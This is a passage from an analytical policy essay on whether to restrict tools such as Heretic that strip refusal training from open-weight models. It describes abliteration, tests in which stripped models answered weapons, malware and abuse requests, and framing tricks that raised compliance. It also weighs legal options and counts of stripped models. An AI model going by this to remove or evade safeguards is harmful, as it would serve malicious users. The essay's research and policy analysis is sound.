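# Should law or norms restrict tools that remove safety training from open-weight AI models?

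## Open-weight models, safety training and the tools that remove it

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and change it. Examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Before release, developers usually put such a model through safety training, a late stage of training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with weapons or malware. But anyone who can change a model can also undo this training, and since late 2025 free software has made that easy for people with no expertise in AI. The policy question is whether law, or the norms of the people who build and host AI, should restrict that software.

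### What it means to publish a model

A language model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to work out what text should follow the text it receives. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), NPR's journalists compare the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. A small model has a few billion weights, and the largest have more than a trillion. Setting them, which is called training, is slow and expensive. After training, the weights are files, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model without involving the developer.

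With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the developer keeps the weights, and customers send their requests over the internet to computers the developer controls. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, this means the developer can still watch for misuse after release, improve the safeguards when someone finds a hole in them, ban users and, if necessary, withdraw the model (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026).

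Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had to do the last of these in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, an open-weight model, in 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* describes how the copies spread across the internet. A developer can stop offering a file, but it cannot delete or change the copies on other people's machines, or see what those people do with them.

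There are still good reasons to publish weights. An organisation can run an open-weight model without sending data back to the developer, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it not to change or disappear. AISI adds that some safety research, including part of its own, needs access to the weights. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change argues that open models help prevent a mass concentration of power (MIT Technology Review, cited in *Media Monitor*, 2026).

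### How a model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text, from which it learns grammar, history, chemistry and programming, as well as any dangerous knowledge the text contains. At this point the model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. The developer then trains it further on sample conversations in which people have demonstrated or rated good replies. When a request is harmful, the right reply is a refusal, and the training adjusts the model's weights until it is likely to refuse that request and similar ones.

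Safety training changes what a model tends to do with its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, bases his analysis in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) on this distinction. In his account, capability limits how much help a model could give, and "disposition", which safety training changes, determines how much of that help it will give.

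Safety training does not work perfectly. Hadley's organisation put harmful requests related to terrorism to 27 models, two of them already stripped of their safety training, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Only 57 percent were full refusals. The compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing) rose from 17 to 42 percent when the testers presented themselves as researchers instead of announcing a wish to cause harm, although the technical content of the requests was the same. The testers tried each request once, with no follow-up and no trickery. Stripped models should therefore be judged against ordinary models that already answer some harmful requests.

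Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by editing the weights or retraining the model. Most of the model's other abilities survive, though Hadley notes that stripped models can perform measurably worse than the originals. The two stripped models in his sample complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests.

Some developers have tried to address the problem by leaving dangerous material out of the training text, as OpenAI did with its open-weight GPT-OSS models. Removing a model's refusals can't supply knowledge it never had. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago doubts that this is enough. He told the Financial Times that such a model might be too naive to notice when someone was using it maliciously.

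### From specialist work to a free tool

Researchers have known for some time that safety training is fragile. Hadley cites two papers from October 2023 that showed this. In one, researchers cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to about 1 percent for less than $200. In June 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues published a study of how language models represent refusal, and the technique now known as "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", dates from about then. For about a year afterward, using it required an understanding of a model's internals.

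Heretic, a free program that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released on GitHub in late 2025, automated the whole process. Its popularity took off in February 2026. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work had once required a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it. He surely overstates this a little, since a $400 laptop can run only small models, but he is right that the work has become much more accessible. It used to require scarce skill, which Heretic made unnecessary. The 2023 figure helps to show that money was never much of an obstacle.

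Orr (2026) reported in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* that the company Alice ran its own test of Heretic on six models in the spring. Alice put 110 dangerous requests to each model before and after using the tool. The requests covered biological and chemical weapons, child exploitation, malware, phishing and violent extremism. The original models consistently refused, while the stripped versions complied with 96 to 100 percent of the requests. Strong safety training gave no visible protection. Nemotron, a model from the chip company Nvidia, refused every request before Heretic was used and none afterward.

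The story reached a wider public in May 2026, when the Financial Times published tests it had run with Alice. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reprints the article. The FT's journalists used Heretic to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The modified model answered questions about poisons that the original refused to discuss. A stripped version of Google's Gemma 3 gave replies about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. Weidmann told the FT that he had stripped the newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, and that people had made more than 3,500 models with his tool.

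Alice had not warned any of the companies before sharing its findings with the newspaper. Google replied that abliteration was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that its own models went through rigorous internal evaluation before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses its open models' capabilities and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk, unless it can reduce that risk sufficiently. GitHub pointed to its rules, which forbid content that directly supports ongoing unlawful attacks but permit code that could be used to develop malware, because it considers such code educational and useful to the security community.

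Google and Meta were in effect both arguing that, because refusals can be removed, the real safeguard is the decision about which capabilities to publish. If that decision is sound, a stripped Gemma is unpleasant but poses limited danger. The tests show that a stripped model will answer, but they cannot settle whether the decision is sound. Neither the newspaper's article nor Orr's summary compares the answers with what a search engine would have found, so neither measures uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what a person could do with other available sources. Alice sells AI safety services, but its compliance figures are still believable because Hadley's two stripped models behaved in much the same way.

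### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a tool that removes safety training matters depends partly on how capable the available open-weight models are. Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 were already well behind the best open-weight models when the Financial Times tested them. By December 2026, the best open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in general ability. Raschka took each leading open-weight model's score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale, then found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days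 behind.

These numbers are less exact than they look. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew to 93 only because another 29 days passed. Laboratories also have private models that may have reached the same scores earlier. An average is safer to rely on. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, while Epoch's figure in October 2025 was about three. On this evidence, open models are staying a few months behind closed ones, with no clear sign that they are catching up.

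In cybersecurity the lag is somewhat longer. In the summer of 2026, AISI tested two open-weight models on 70 separate tasks and on simulated company networks that a model had to break into step by step. The better of the two, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months before it, whereas the lag through most of 2025 had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. The two results come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again.

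Half a year is a short time when closed models have just made a leap, as they did in April 2026. Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. The company gave it only to selected defenders, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had strong abilities of the same kind.

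Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with the makers of open models, so their alarm calls for some caution. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, without anyone removing its safety training. AISI, which has no product to sell, likewise found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests. These findings complicate the case for restricting removal tools, because such tools make little difference where a developer has put in little safety training.

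The top-ranked model is rarely one that a person can run at home. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs far more than a household computer. Researchers have removed refusals from a model of one trillion parameters, but Hadley writes that the process is uncertain at the frontier and can damage the model. He adds that nobody has publicly shown whether the newest releases would resist it. He doubts that size offers much protection, because one well-equipped operator could remove a large model's refusals and offer it to everyone as an online service. Models small enough for a home graphics card lag further behind the frontier, though Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that they match it within a year or less.

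### Who wants a restriction and who opposes one

Most of the public debate has been about open-weight models themselves, rather than the tools that remove their safety training. In July 2026, Hsiao (2026), in *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI*, noted a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls. Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, led the other side. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending open weights, and Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not. Neither position commits anyone to a view on Heretic, since a person could sign the letter and still want to get rid of tools that remove safety training in order to keep open models respectable.

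Pressure to act on stripped models comes mainly from people who work on terrorism and security. Members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of such models in April 2026, and one of them, Andy Ogles, called their availability frightening. Hadley wants developers to try to strip their own models before release and publish the result. He also wants duties for the platforms that store models and the companies that run them for customers. He says explicitly that he does not oppose open models, and his proposals would not restrict the tools used to strip them.

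Weidmann is the most visible opponent, and he objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. Others have practical uses for models that don't refuse. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, told NPR that police might use one to simulate an attack. Schwartz, whose company first raised the alarm, mentioned cybersecurity research as another use.

A sound answer therefore needs evidence of how much harm would not have happened without the tools, given everything else a malicious person could use, and of how much research and defensive work a restriction would hinder or deter. Both kinds of evidence are hard to collect. A model without its safety training runs on its owner's computer, where no company records the questions, and researchers who drop a project for fear of the law rarely report this publicly.

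## What a restriction could cover

A legislature could restrict tools that strip safety training in several different ways, depending on whom it targets. Usually, different people write the tool, run it on a model, upload the result, and use that result to commit a crime. Sometimes a company also sells access to the modified model. A law could apply to any of them. It would also have to define forbidden tools or models clearly enough for courts to recognise them, and say what counts as the safety training that people may not remove.

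### Five possible targets

The earliest act a law could restrict is publishing a stripping tool. For Heretic, such a law would cover Weidmann and possibly GitHub, which stores his code. One tool works on models from many developers, so restricting publication would affect many models. But the publisher is far removed from any harm, since he doesn't know who downloads the program, which model they use it on or what they ask the model afterward.

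A law could instead forbid removing a model's safety training, whatever software a person uses. That would cover novelists, would-be poisoners and safety researchers, all working on their own machines, where an inspector would rarely see them. The U.S. Clean Air Act (*42 USC 7522*) already treats the act and the tool as separate offences. One clause prohibits disabling a vehicle's emission controls, and another prohibits making, selling or installing parts that do so. After the buyer has taken delivery, disabling the controls is an offence only if done knowingly.

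Many people who want a stripped model download one that someone else has uploaded instead of using a tool themselves. A restriction on distributing stripped models would apply to the uploader, to anyone who repackages the model for ordinary computers and redistributes it, and perhaps to the host. A host can see the file and take it down, so this rule would be easier to enforce than a ban on stripping models in private.

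A company can also sell access to a stripped model without releasing the weights. Abliteration AI, a startup in Palo Alto, sells access to a stripped version of GLM-5.3. According to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), the company stripped the model itself, runs it on its own computers and offers no download. A ban on publishing stripping tools or distributing stripped models would not cover this. Yet such a company has the same control over its customers as the developer of a closed model. *Guardrails Under Test* makes a similar point about firms that run models for others, and recommends that they do proportionate checks on customers who use stripped models at scale.

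The last target is the person who uses a stripped model to commit a crime. Fraud and attempted murder are crimes whatever software the offender used, so a new law might add little beyond a heavier sentence. Such a law would not restrict anyone else, but it would usually apply only after someone had done harm or started to.

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, offers a way to choose among these people. He would place duties on whoever could still have changed the outcome: developers for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for what their systems may do, and users for deliberate misuse. His list omits toolmakers, who arguably belong on it because they decide whether to publish a tool and can't take it back afterward. Developers who publish weights are in the same position, and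 Buytaert would let a government block them only on clear evidence that release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. It is hard to see why blocking a tool should be easier to justify than blocking the model it modifies.

### Four ways to draw the line

A restriction could separate forbidden from permitted tools by what they were designed to do. American law on breaking copy protection relies partly on this test, which spares general software that someone happens to misuse. But a tool's effect can differ from its purpose. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a patch that strengthens refusals in retrained models, and warns that misuse of the same files could weaken them. The paper recommends handling these files as controlled items. A rule about design would rightly permit the patch, but it would also permit a tool for removing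 safety training if its maker could convincingly present it as a safety product.

Some research tools have several possible uses, so they can't be judged by a single purpose. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) presents a general way to remove a chosen behaviour from a model. One of its test cases was a refusal to write fiction about consenting adults, but the paper acknowledges in its ethics statement that the procedure could also remove a safety behaviour.

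Under emissions law, a part is illegal if "a principal effect" of it is to defeat the emission controls, even if the part also gives the engine more power. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notes that liability also depends on what the person knows or should know, which gives some protection to a shop with no reason for suspicion. A similar rule for tools that remove safety training would avoid arguments about a programmer's motives, but a court would still have to decide which of a program's effects are principal.

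Marketing is easier to prove, since the evidence is on the seller's own website. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reported that Abliteration AI advertises AI that "doesn't say no". A rule about marketing is also easy to evade, because a seller can change the description and keep the product. Sellers of car parts tried something similar by advertising parts for "racing-use only". In 2007, SEMA's *EPA Targets Illegal MIL Eliminator Devices* warned the trade that these parts could still be illegal defeat devices. The label did not exempt them because the statute applies to parts based on their effect. A stripping tool marked "for research only" would probably escape a rule that covered only marketing.

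Restricting by the user's intent seems fairest, because it separates the poisoner from the police trainer. It works for stripping a model and for criminal use, but makes little sense for publishing a tool, which may have thousands of users with different aims. Weidmann's view of AI fits this approach best. He told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that AI resembles a search engine, a tool that criminals use along with everybody else. But users can easily lie about their intent. If a company asked customers why they wanted a stripped model, many would presumably claim to be researchers.

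### Seven hard cases

The table shows how each line would treat seven cases, where "Yes" means the restriction would apply. It assumes that a law already covers the relevant activity, such as selling access, and that "safety training" means every refusal a developer has trained into a model.

| Case | Design purpose | Effect | Marketing | User's intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General retraining library | No | Only if any loss of refusals counts | No | Only users who mean harm |
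| Research paper explaining refusals | No | Only if what readers build from it counts | No | Only readers who mean harm |
| Automated stripping tool (Heretic) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its description advertises stripping | Only users who mean harm |
| Paid access to a stripped model (Abliteration AI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only customers who mean harm |
| Model edited to remove state censorship (R1 1776) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only users who mean harm |
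| Model released with few refusals | No | No, since nobody removed any | Only if the developer advertises the lack of refusals | Only users who mean harm |
| Evaluator who strips a model to test it | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Companies use general retraining libraries to teach models about their own products or legal documents. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that retraining with no bad purpose can still weaken refusals. If the law counted any loss of refusals, a firm could break it by accident while training a model to answer questions about invoices. The emissions wording avoids this result, because weakening refusals is not a principal effect of the library. But under that wording, a programmer could put a function for removing safety training in a large library and argue that it was a minor feature.

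The 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues is the obvious example of a research paper that explains refusals. Others "rapidly operationalized" its finding into public tools, according to *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026). The study therefore helped people strip safety training from models, but defenders also need to know how refusals work, and *Decoy Direction Optimization* itself proposes a defence against stripping. A rule broad enough to cover the 2024 study would restrict scientific publication and would probably cover much of the research on defences.

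Heretic is the easy case, since its purpose and effect are the same. Abliteration AI is harder because its lawyers could point to a different purpose. The company removed refusals on purpose, but a co-founder says the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration AI launches service for uncensored AI models*. Whether a rule about design applies may depend on whether a judge looks at the immediate purpose or the ultimate one. Defenders need models that don't refuse, so a court could not dismiss the claim as a pretext. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the service's models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, but SC Media reported that the service had no robust identity checks, so its claim to serve defenders rests largely on trust.

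A broad law could restrict models it wasn't meant to cover, such as R1 1776. The American AI search company Perplexity released this version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025, after retraining it to overcome Chinese censorship, as The Decoder reported in *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Perplexity had experts identify about 300 sensitive topics, according to eWeek. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original model avoided any forecast and restated China's claim to the island, while R1 1776 gave a financial analysis. A law based on design, effect or marketing would probably restrict R1 1776, even though few people who worry about models stripped of safety training are worried about this one.

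A developer who trains few refusals into a model presents the opposite problem. The published weights may behave much like those of a stripped model, even though nobody has removed anything. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a joint British and American evaluation, which found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai chose temporary guardrails for GLM-5.3, while OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting software flaws.

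A ban on removal would not cover any of this, and it might give developers a small reason to leave refusals out, since their customers would then have nothing that was illegal to remove. Closing the gap would require a different and much broader law that obliged developers to install safeguards. Gizmodo reported that, as of September 2026, no US federal policy required particular safeguards, and the government's new scheme for checking models before release was voluntary and exempted open-source models.

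Hadley wants developers to try to strip their own models before release, and Casper and colleagues call tests of tampering necessary for judging real-world risk. A ban on stripping would make both kinds of testing illegal, along with the Financial Times's tests, unless it included an exception for evaluators. American vehicle safety law offers a possible template. Under *§ 30122. Making safety devices and elements inoperative* in the U.S. Code, a garage may disable a safety device if it reasonably believes that nobody will use the vehicle except for testing or a similar purpose. A stripped model is easier to copy than a car, so an exception for AI would also need a rule about what evaluators do with the files afterward.

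A rule based on how a tool is marketed comes closest to sorting these cases sensibly, because it would cover Heretic and Abliteration AI but not the library, the paper or the evaluator. It is also the easiest rule to evade. A rule based on a tool's principal effect, with an exception for testing, would be harder to evade. Neither rule would exempt R1 1776 as long as "safety training" includes every refusal.

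### What counts as safety training

Developers train models to refuse requests for many reasons, and the refusals cover subjects as different as nerve agents and sex scenes. Models also turn down innocuous requests by mistake, and users complain about this.

Political refusals are the hardest to separate from other refusals. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country they concerned. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when that country was China. They were also more reluctant to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even for peaceful, pro-government gatherings. The experiment cannot show that Chinese regulation caused the pattern, because these models also differ from the others in training data and design.

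Chinese rules, however, put political and other refusals under one heading. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 safety risks. They include subverting state power and harming the national image, alongside terrorism, obscenity and discrimination. Providers must keep at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse, covering risks from two groups, including the political risks and discrimination. The standard has no separate entry for help with building weapons or writing malware. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, explains that an earlier technical document mentioned such dangers, but the 2024 draft of the standard dropped the reference.

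Models made outside China also refuse to discuss some political figures. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found such refusals in every model it tested, and the French company Mistral's model was among those that refused most often. Some of these refusals probably occurred only because the model had no information about the person.

A legislature could protect every refusal a developer trains into a model, rather than choosing among them. Such a law would be simple to write, but it would give every company's own rules the force of law. An American who removed Chinese censorship from a model on a home computer could be breaking American law. Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions trained into the weights remain in every copy, wherever someone runs it, so the problem would arise with any censored model that people download.

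Vehicle law avoids this difficulty because it protects only devices that manufacturers install to meet an official safety standard. A carmaker can't get other parts protected by calling them safety features. American AI law has no such standard. China has one, but using it would also protect political refusals, which an American legislature would presumably want to leave out.

The remaining option is to list dangerous subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons, and protect only the refusals that concern them. This is technically plausible, since researchers in *Refusal Steering* (2025) cut one Chinese model's political refusals from 92 to 24 percent while keeping its score at 99 percent on a standard safety test of harmful requests. Under such a list, R1 1776 would be legal if its retraining had left the listed refusals intact, but Heretic would still be covered because it removes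 those refusals too. However, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) describes telling censorship from other refusals as inherently difficult. Both findings can be true, because engineers can separate two groups of refusals once somebody has sorted the requests, but sorting them takes judgement. In cybersecurity, for example, the same request may come from an attacker or a defender.

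A list would still leave open how much removal is too much, because even a single model refuses some harmful requests and answers others. In Hadley's tests, 15 percent of responses began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the harmful content, and a statute would have to specify whether those count as refusals. It would also need a set of test questions and a pass mark. The draft Chinese standard had both, and required a model to refuse more than 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. Many of the unmodified models Hadley tested would fail by that measure.

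## Whether the tools increased the supply and use of stripped models

Restricting stripping tools can reduce harm only if the tools increase the number of stripped models or the number of people using them. Heretic is a fairly good test because it appeared suddenly in late 2025, so researchers can compare the months before and after its release. The number of new stripped models rose sharply after the release, but it is much less clear whether more people are using them.

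### New models before and after Heretic

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), has the most detailed figures. The company searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for 55 terms that people use to describe stripped models, some of them in Chinese or Japanese. It also collected everything that 15 prolific makers had published. The language model GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results. It discarded about 30 percent as irrelevant and classed 3,471 as original stripped models, meaning that the uploader had removed the refusals. It classed another 8,164 as compressed copies, made to fit on ordinary computers. The data run from January 2024 to early March 2026.

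People published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Heretic produced none of the models from October 2025, 132 of those from November, and 54 percent of the new original models in early 2026.

If Heretic produced 54 percent of the 338 models a month, it produced about 183, and the other 155 were made in other ways. That 155 is still well above the earlier 89, so something else also contributed to the rise. By this rough calculation, Heretic accounts for 183 of the 249 extra models a month, or almost three-quarters.

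This estimate is too high if some Heretic users would otherwise have stripped models by older methods, which seems likely for the experienced ones. It is too low if some of the 155 were also made with Heretic, which is possible because 10a Labs could not identify the tool behind 38 percent of the originals in its whole sample. The starting figure of 89 is also uncertain because it is an average over almost two years. In November 2025, about 106 new models had no recorded link to Heretic, so the pace just before Heretic's release may have been higher than 89. Starting from 106 would raise Heretic's share of the increase to about 79 percent.

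No person checked GPT-5's sorting, so an unknown number of models are in the wrong category. That would distort the comparison only if the errors were more common in one period than the other. A bigger worry is that Heretic users may label their models more clearly than earlier makers did, which would make the newer models easier to find. Some makers had probably also deleted old models before 10a Labs searched, which would make the counts for earlier months too low. None of this seems large enough to explain a fourfold rise.

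Heretic seems to have encouraged people to keep stripping models. Its users made an average of 4.6 stripped models each, and just under half made only one, compared with about 70 percent of people who removed refusals by retraining. 10a Labs also credits the tool with increasing the number of makers from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, but the company's averages suggest a smaller role. At 4.6 models per person, the approximately 820 Heretic models would have come from roughly 180 users, fewer than half of the 415 newcomers. Some of the others may have used Heretic without mentioning it.

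Having more stripped models available does not necessarily help a malicious person. One Heretic user stripped models from 72 families in 79 days, and 41 percent of the entries 10a Labs found were small models with three to eight billion parameters. Someone who wants a stripped model of that size needs only one that works well, and there were plenty before Heretic. It would be more useful to know how soon a stripped version appears after a new model's release, and whether Heretic has reduced that time. Weidmann's account of stripping Gemma 4 within 90 minutes suggests that it has, but 10a Labs did not measure this.

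### Growth that began before Heretic

Models without refusals were already multiplying in 2023. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced which models and training datasets people had derived from others, which let them find models whose descriptions did not mention missing safeguards. By July 2025 they had identified 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones each month grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, more than half a year before Heretic was released.

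Those monthly figures include compressed copies, so they cannot be compared with the 89 originals a month that 10a Labs counted. Copies made up 8,647 of the 11,598 models. Abliteration, the method that Heretic automates, produced only 548.

Lin and colleagues also used a broad definition, which covered models that had never had proper safeguards as well as those that had lost them. The most downloaded model on their list was Mistral 7B, with almost 20 million downloads. The French company Mistral released it without any moderation. The top ten models, most of which were developers' own releases, had 85 million downloads, nearly half the total for all 11,598 models. By comparison, *what does abliteration actually cost* gives about 216,000 downloads for one of the most popular models from a leading maker of stripped models. Claims about "uncensored" models with millions of downloads are therefore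 mostly about models that were released without proper safeguards and didn't need a tool to strip them.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found 8,608 model repositories, the folders in which Hugging Face users publish models, belonging to 1,303 accounts in September 2025. The search terms included "roleplay", so the total probably includes models that people adapted to play fictional characters and that still refuse other requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models on 50 unsafe requests, and they complied with 80 percent on average, compared with 19 percent for unmodified models. This means the labels were mostly accurate, at least in this small sample.

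Sokhansanj noticed that growth had slowed by August 2025 and suggested the reason was that developers were releasing fewer notable models to modify. If so, the jump after Heretic's release is harder to attribute to an existing trend. However, Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that total downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models rose sixfold in the year to March 2026. Interest in stripped models would probably have grown with the use of open models overall, even if Weidmann had never published Heretic.

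Heretic may also have improved the quality of stripped models, which these counts don't measure. Lin and colleagues tested a sample of abliterated models that predated Heretic and found that they answered 68 percent of harmful requests. The models that Alice stripped with Heretic answered nearly all of the harmful requests they were given. The two tests used different requests and models, so the gap only suggests that Heretic improved quality.

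Politicians hear simpler numbers. NCITE (2026), the federally funded counterterrorism centre in Nebraska where Samuel Hunter works, reported in September that no abliterated models existed in 2023 and that there were now more than 5,000. The increase looks so large partly because the count excludes models that people stripped by retraining, which some were already doing in 2023.

In May, Michigan Public had reported a higher count of more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. NCITE describes the total as steadily rising, so it is unlikely to have fallen over the summer. The two counts presumably used different searches or treated copies differently.

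NCITE's research also indicates that abliterated models now outnumber models stripped by other methods. In mid-2025, Lin and colleagues found about three times as many models made by training on uncensored data as by abliteration. This reversal could have happened because an easy tool attracted new makers or because existing makers switched to an easier method, though only new makers would add much to the supply.

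### What people built with the models

10a Labs also looked for signs of use by searching GitHub for applications that run on, recommend or default to a stripped model. It found 1,643. Programmers were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, several months before Heretic existed.

10a Labs attributes the growth to easier installation. Ollama, a free program for downloading and running open models, had matured by then. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications mention it, while only 14 percent mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the applications use one family of models that predates Heretic. According to 10a Labs, they use it mainly because Ollama's catalogue offers it by default, so a programmer can install it with a single command.

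This explanation is plausible, but AI coding assistants also improved quickly in 2025 and made small applications of every kind easier to write. 10a Labs gives no figures for applications built on ordinary models, which would help to separate the two causes. Its data also end in early March 2026, only weeks after Heretic's popularity rose sharply, so programmers had had little time to build anything with the new models. Heretic can't have started the rise in applications, but it may have added to it since.

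If ease of installation does drive use, restricting Heretic would not affect much of that use. Programmers could keep using the older models in Ollama's catalogue or the compressed copies, which average 2.4 per original.

10a Labs classified 25 percent of the applications, 411 in all, as "explicitly malicious", which is the figure campaigners are most likely to quote. The label covered applications designed for hacking, fraud or generating malware, and also content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. That last category is vague enough to include erotic fiction about adults. 10a Labs classified the remaining 75 percent as "ambiguous" and none as harmless, although 16 percent of the applications process documents.

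The label describes what an application appears to be for, not whether it works, whether anyone used it or whether its author meant harm. The sample contains 257 cybersecurity tools, which may serve defenders as well as criminals, but only nine dedicated malware generators. Many of the applications probably have hardly any users. GitHub users star projects they like or want to find again, and the applications have an average of about seven stars each, or about 11,600 in total.

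Human reviewers arrived at a much lower figure. Two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues spent seven days reviewing 1,045 GitHub projects. They found 229 applications that used uncensored models and judged 14 of them, about 6 percent, to be malicious. Eleven of these were for role-play, including one that imitated Hitler, three were for explicit stories, and none was for hacking. The reviewers said most of the other applications had benign purposes. The fourfold difference suggests that the 25 percent figure depends a good deal on who or what does the sorting and on the definition of malicious. It doesn't prove that 10a Labs's language model was wrong, because the two samples differ in date and in how the researchers chose them.

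Lin and colleagues found more to worry about among web services, identifying 52 that ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered explicit role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, some of them paying at least $19.99 a month. All 52 services were operating before Heretic's release, so they are evidence of demand for models without refusals, but not of the tool's effects.

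### Downloads, users and offenders

Download counts do not reliably show how many people use stripped models. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files as a download, including requests that only check a file's details without fetching it. Its standard figures also include repeat downloads by the same user, so someone who runs a model on a newly rented computer every morning may add a download each day.

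Lambert and Brand note that bots and automated software tests also inflate download counts, particularly for small models, and many stripped models are small. The counts can also understate use. A company that downloads a stripped model once and sells access to it, as a service like Abliteration AI could, might have thousands of customers but add only one download to the count.

Even with this inflation, stripped models appear to be a small part of what people download. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across all 8,608 repositories, although figures were missing for about a tenth of them. One popular ordinary model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, had 38.4 million.

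Better figures are possible. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to count at most one download per user per day. They also excluded models more than a year old from some of their analysis, because outdated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, so the company could presumably do the same for stripped models in the months before and after Heretic's release, which would be far more informative than another count of how many models exist.

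There is little evidence of what people did with the models beyond anecdotes and the makers' own descriptions. When Lin and colleagues sorted those descriptions, they counted 5,056 models advertised for uncensored content in general, 3,446 for explicit role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity, with some models in more than one group. A person who downloads one of these models might be writing erotica, testing a company's network, planning a fraud or just curious, and only some of these people are doing anything wrong.

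Misuse may still be common, as it was in one case where researchers could see the requests. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 73 percent of monitored requests to widely used image tools on Hugging Face were sexual, and that 83 percent of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. These percentages can't be applied to stripped language models, because the people who download them may well want different things from people who use image tools.

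## Whether stripped models have added to real harm

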